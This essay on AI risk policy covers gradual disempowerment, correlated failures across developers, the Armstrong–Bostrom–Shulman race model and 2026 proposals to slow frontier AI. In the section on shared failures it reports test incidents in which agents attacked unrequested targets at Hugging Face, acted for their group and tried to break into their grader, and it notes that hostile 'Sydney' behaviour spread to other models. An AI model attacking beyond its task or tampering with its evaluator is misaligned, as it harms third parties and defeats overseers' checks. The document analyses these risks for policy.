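*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, guesses that a catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, so if AI systems really are aligned with what people want, refusing to let them decide could be a serious mistake. And if problems emerge gradually, people may be able to deal with them as they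 appear.

How good such a handover would be depends on whom the AI obeys. Systems that obey one leader would make a coup easier. Even if the systems obey the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they can't change.

Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that once AI systems do what people intend, people still face a second problem, which is keeping control of a world in which AI is better than them at nearly everything. He accepts that people could deliberately plan for a good future that they don't control, but he thinks a good future is much less likely if they lose control by accident.

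Whether people can respond in time depends on competition. Christiano and Kulveit et al. both warn that a country that noticed the problem and limited automation might fall behind its neighbours economically and militarily. Citizens could therefore understand what was happening and still feel unable to stop it. But countries have sometimes agreed to limits that none would have adopted alone, and a slow process at least leaves time to negotiate.

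Gradual emergence might also not be smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is shaky, because mass unemployment could bring riots, strikes or new governments long before people became powerless. Such a backlash might preserve people's influence or turn a gradual decline into a sudden crisis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as non-linear, with small disruptions weakening society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe.

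If AI emerges gradually and the same competitive pressure pushes every country towards gradual disempowerment, the range of outcomes could be narrow, with nearly all of them bad.

### Do developers' systems fail independently?

In the variance formula, having many developers reduces variance only to the extent that the value of what they do is uncorrelated. The same is true of failures. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance that its AI fails badly. The table compares independent failures with two kinds of shared failure. In the middle row, a flaw common to all five systems accounts for half of each developer's risk.

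| Cause of failures | Chance that all five fail | Chance that at least one fails | Standard deviation of the share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.001% | 41% | 13 points |
| Half shared | 5% | 28% | 23 points |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% | 30 points |

On average, 10% of the systems fail in every row. If the world is safe as long as one developer's AI works and can contain the others, independent failures are by far the best case. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, independent failures are the worst case, and five identical systems would be safer.

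Adding developers doesn't help much if they all share a flaw. In the middle row, five developers reduce the variance to 58% of what it would be with one, and a thousand would reduce it only to 47%.

Models from the leading developers are likely to share flaws, because these developers use similar designs and much of the same data, and distillation can pass on a rival's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and later models learned from those posts. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1.

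The test incidents of 2026 are a more serious example. In July, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that graded them. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Meta and Google had test incidents too.

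This is only weak evidence that developers' systems fail together. The Meta and Google cases involved the same outside testing partner, so they aren't independent, and the way the tests were run may explain part of what happened. Companies also run similar tests, which tend to uncover similar faults. Finally, many companies can have incidents without a common cause. If four companies each independently had a 90% chance of such an incident, all four would have one about 66% of the time.

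The incidents also happened at different times, whereas the failures in Christiano's second story all happen at once. A fault that appears at one company in April and another in July gives everyone a chance to learn from the first case. It would be far worse if the same fault appeared in every system on the day of a major cyberattack.

### Why a race can make AI less safe

Dividing power among several developers also puts them in competition, which can affect how careful each of them is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

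Each team values building a successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the trade-off works like this:

1. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε increases its chance of winning by ε/µ.
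2. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival that is equally careful.
3. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster.
4. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or when s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, while teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4. The table gives the risk of disaster in this case and two others, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e still at 0.5.

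| Range of capability (µ) | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Its own capability | 3% | 1.3% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks only if the runner-up is close behind, and the gap between the top two is smaller with more teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Then only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

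Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are never more dangerous than teams that know more, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. But when µ is 1, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Copying, leaks and shared methods bring teams' capabilities closer together, which in this model is like lowering µ. When two teams each know only their own capability, lowering µ from 5 to 1 raises the risk from 3% to 56%. Copying, leaks and shared methods can therefore make all teams less careful, even as they keep power divided.

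However, gradual emergence could also reduce e. If the runner-up still gets a good share of the market and keeps its freedom, companies have less to fear from losing. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, only the product of e and n matters, so five teams with e at 0.2 are as safe as two with e at 0.5. A race among many companies is therefore most dangerous when they all believe the winner will take everything.

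The simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that there is only one finish line, that safety always slows a team down, and that nobody learns from a small accident. One reader objected that teams need a certain amount of safety for their systems to work at all. This is a fair point about commercial products, since few customers will pay for an AI that deletes their files. It is less reassuring about faults that appear only in very capable systems, which customers may not see until it is too late.

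### What would slowing down change?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models capable enough to deceive people and attack computers, which they couldn't do when others called for a pause in 2023.

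His plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators about the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the general idea, and Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. President Trump refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". In the race model, that is close to believing that e is 1. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. After Trump's refusal, the White House still backed embedded evaluators in a voluntary accord with the industry and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting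 AI incidents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for legislation and suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. He also wants regulators to be able to block models that become more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

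These measures may gain very little time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate their effects.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

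He expects the six-week training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are very uncertain.

Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would go further than a pause and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

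A slowdown could make a catastrophe less likely without narrowing the range of outcomes. If survival counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, a slowdown that reduces the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% raises the average outcome from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the variance from 0.16 to 0.09. A slowdown that reduces the chance from 80% to 50% also raises the average, from 0.2 to 0.5, but it increases the variance from 0.16 to 0.25. Whether a slowdown narrows the spread therefore depends on the initial chance of catastrophe, which people disagree about enormously.

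Common standards could also make developers more likely to fail together. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failure, and the same team of evaluators then checks all of them. If the checks halve each developer's risk, and all the remaining risk comes from a blind spot that affects all five at once, the chance that at least one fails drops from 41% to 5%, but the chance that all five fail rises from almost zero to 5%. That is probably a good trade if any single failure could be a catastrophe. Using several teams of evaluators with different methods would reduce the remaining risk.

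A legal minimum for safety could do more than voluntary restraint. In the race model, if every team has to keep its safety at 0.9 or above, the risk of disaster can't exceed 10%, however many teams there are and however much they dislike one another. But this limit holds only if the rule covers every team. If µ is 1 and one of two teams keeps to 0.9 while the other chooses 0.5, the less careful team wins 82% of the time and the risk rises to 43%.

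Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants mandatory rules because one company that ignores voluntary standards could endanger the public. An American law would bind every leading American developer but not the Chinese developers, who are only months behind.
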